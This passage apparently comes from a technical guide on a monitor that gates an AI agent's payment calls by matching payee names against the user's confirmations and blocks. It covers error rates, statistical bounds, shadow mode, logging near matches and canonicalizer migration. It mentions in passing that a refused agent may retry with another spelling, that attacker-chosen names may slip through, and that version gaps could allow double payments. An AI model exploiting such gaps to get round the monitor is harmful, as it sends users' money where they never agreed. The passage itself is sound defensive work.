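| Comparison | Needless blocks among 980 | False matches among 20 | Total errors | Share of refusals that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal equality | 98 | 0 | 98 | 98 of 118 |
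| Formats normalized | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Legal forms dropped too | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 of 23 |

The last comparison makes the fewest errors but is probably the worst choice. Compared with the second, it avoids five needless blocks, which saves the user perhaps five minutes. But if each wrong payment is 1,500 euros, it also allows 3,000 euros to go to companies the user never confirmed.

The developer should report the two rates separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide this. The two false matches are 0.2% of all payments but 10% of the calls the rule is meant to stop. With literal equality, over 80% of refusals are needless, and a user who sees so many may start approving everything.

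To estimate such rates before deployment, the developer can draw test pairs at random from real calls. Finding no errors doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in 300 independent pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

Even if 300 pairs show no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs approximates this upper bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

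The developer needs a separate sample for each kind of error. If 300 pairs that must match produce no false mismatches, the false mismatch rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10 needless blocks among the 980 correct payments. If 300 pairs that must differ produce no false matches, the false match rate could also still be about 1%. With 20 wrong calls in every 1,000, that rate would let through about one wrong payment in every 5,000 calls.

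Labelling errors can distort this estimate. If 3% of 300 pairs labelled "different" were really the same, a perfect canonicalizer would appear to make nine false matches, so someone has to examine each apparent error before counting it. The bound also covers only pairs like those in the sample, and may not hold for payee names that an attacker chooses deliberately. A hand-picked list of difficult spellings is better at finding bugs but doesn't give an error rate.

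### Running the new comparison in shadow mode

Recorded runs are also a biased sample of future ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, in the context of scheduling agents' work, that a log leaves out requests rejected earlier and can't show how people will respond to a new policy. Similarly, if the monitor refuses an agent's call, the agent may try another spelling, which the old log doesn't contain. The book advises testing on data from a later period that wasn't used in the design, then in shadow mode, and then on a small share of live work.

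In shadow mode, the old comparison still determines whether a tool call is allowed, while the new comparison's result is only logged. The language-model gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) introduces new controls this way, so they block nothing until administrators understand their effect.

Even a short shadow period can be useful. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) looks for signs of fabricated content in an agent system. On its first day in shadow mode, one check misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the check that day, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days. Because a broken monitor would also have raised no alarms, it was important that the developers repeated their offline tests, in which the monitor still caught all six target cases.

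### Logging near matches

After deployment, the log should make likely errors easy to find. Which pairs are worth recording depends on the rule and the verdict:

| Rule | Verdict | Record the pair if | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | refused | the payee loosely matches a confirmed one | needless block |
| Confirmation | allowed | the raw texts differ | gap |
| Blocking | allowed | the payee is similar to a blocked one | gap |
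| Blocking | refused | the raw texts differ | needless block |

The two rows with possible gaps need a regular review, because users rarely report them. An entry should hold both raw values, both canonical forms, the canonicalizer's version and the step that made the values match or kept them apart:

```
{"rule": "confirmation", "verdict": "allowed", "normalizer": "v12",
 "confirmed": "Nordwind GmbH", "executed": "Nordwind AG",
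 "form": "nordwind", "merged_by": "drop_legal_form"}
```

If a reviewer finds that `drop_legal_form` causes most of the false matches, the developer knows which step to remove. Each reviewed pair can go into the list of test pairs, so a later version doesn't repeat the error.

These entries contain only pairs that somewhat resemble each other. If a blocked company changes its name completely, a payment to it may go through without being recorded as a near match. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of ordinary verdicts and a record of refunds and disputed payments.

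### Changing the canonicalizer when old confirmations exist

Fixing an error changes the canonical forms, but old confirmations and blocks may still be stored in the previous form. For example, the 2015 version of Saint-Andre's rules removed capitals with case folding, which also turns the German ß into "ss". The 2017 version only converts letters to lower case, so ß stays the same.

Suppose a monitor makes the same change between versions 12 and 13. Version 12 stored Groß GmbH as "gross gmbh", whereas version 13 produces "groß gmbh". Gross GmbH is a different company:

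| Old record, stored as "gross gmbh" | Payment under version 13 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation for Groß GmbH | Groß GmbH | needless block |
| Confirmation for Groß GmbH | Gross GmbH | gap |
| Block on Groß GmbH | Groß GmbH | gap |

If the monitor kept the raw values, the developer can recompute every stored form with version 13 before switching. The recomputation must cover past payments as well as confirmations. Otherwise, under a rule that allows one payment per confirmation, the monitor would no longer match an old payment to the confirmation it used up, and the agent could pay again.

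If only canonical forms remain, conversion is possible when the new version merges everything the old one merged. The new form then depends only on the old one, so some function d satisfies

```
c_new(y) = d(c_old(y))
```

and the developer can apply d to each stored form. For example, if the new version only adds a step that removes hyphens, the developer can remove them from the stored forms too. When the new version separates values that the old one merged, no such function exists. The stored text "gross gmbh" could have come from either company. If the monitor stored only hashes of the forms, even removing hyphens is impossible.

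If conversion fails, the user should confirm the payee again. Blocks should stay in force in the meantime, so the monitor can keep running version 12 for old blocks and refuse any payment whose version 12 form matches one. This also stops payments to Gross GmbH until someone settles which company the user meant.

During the switch, the confirmation service and the monitor may briefly run different versions of the canonicalizer. The monitor should never directly compare canonical forms from different versions. It can recompute one from the raw value or refuse the call. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* reports its saved and enforced policy revisions separately, so administrators can see when a change has taken effect. A monitor can do the same for its canonicalizer and accept new confirmations under version 13 only once every part of the system uses it.
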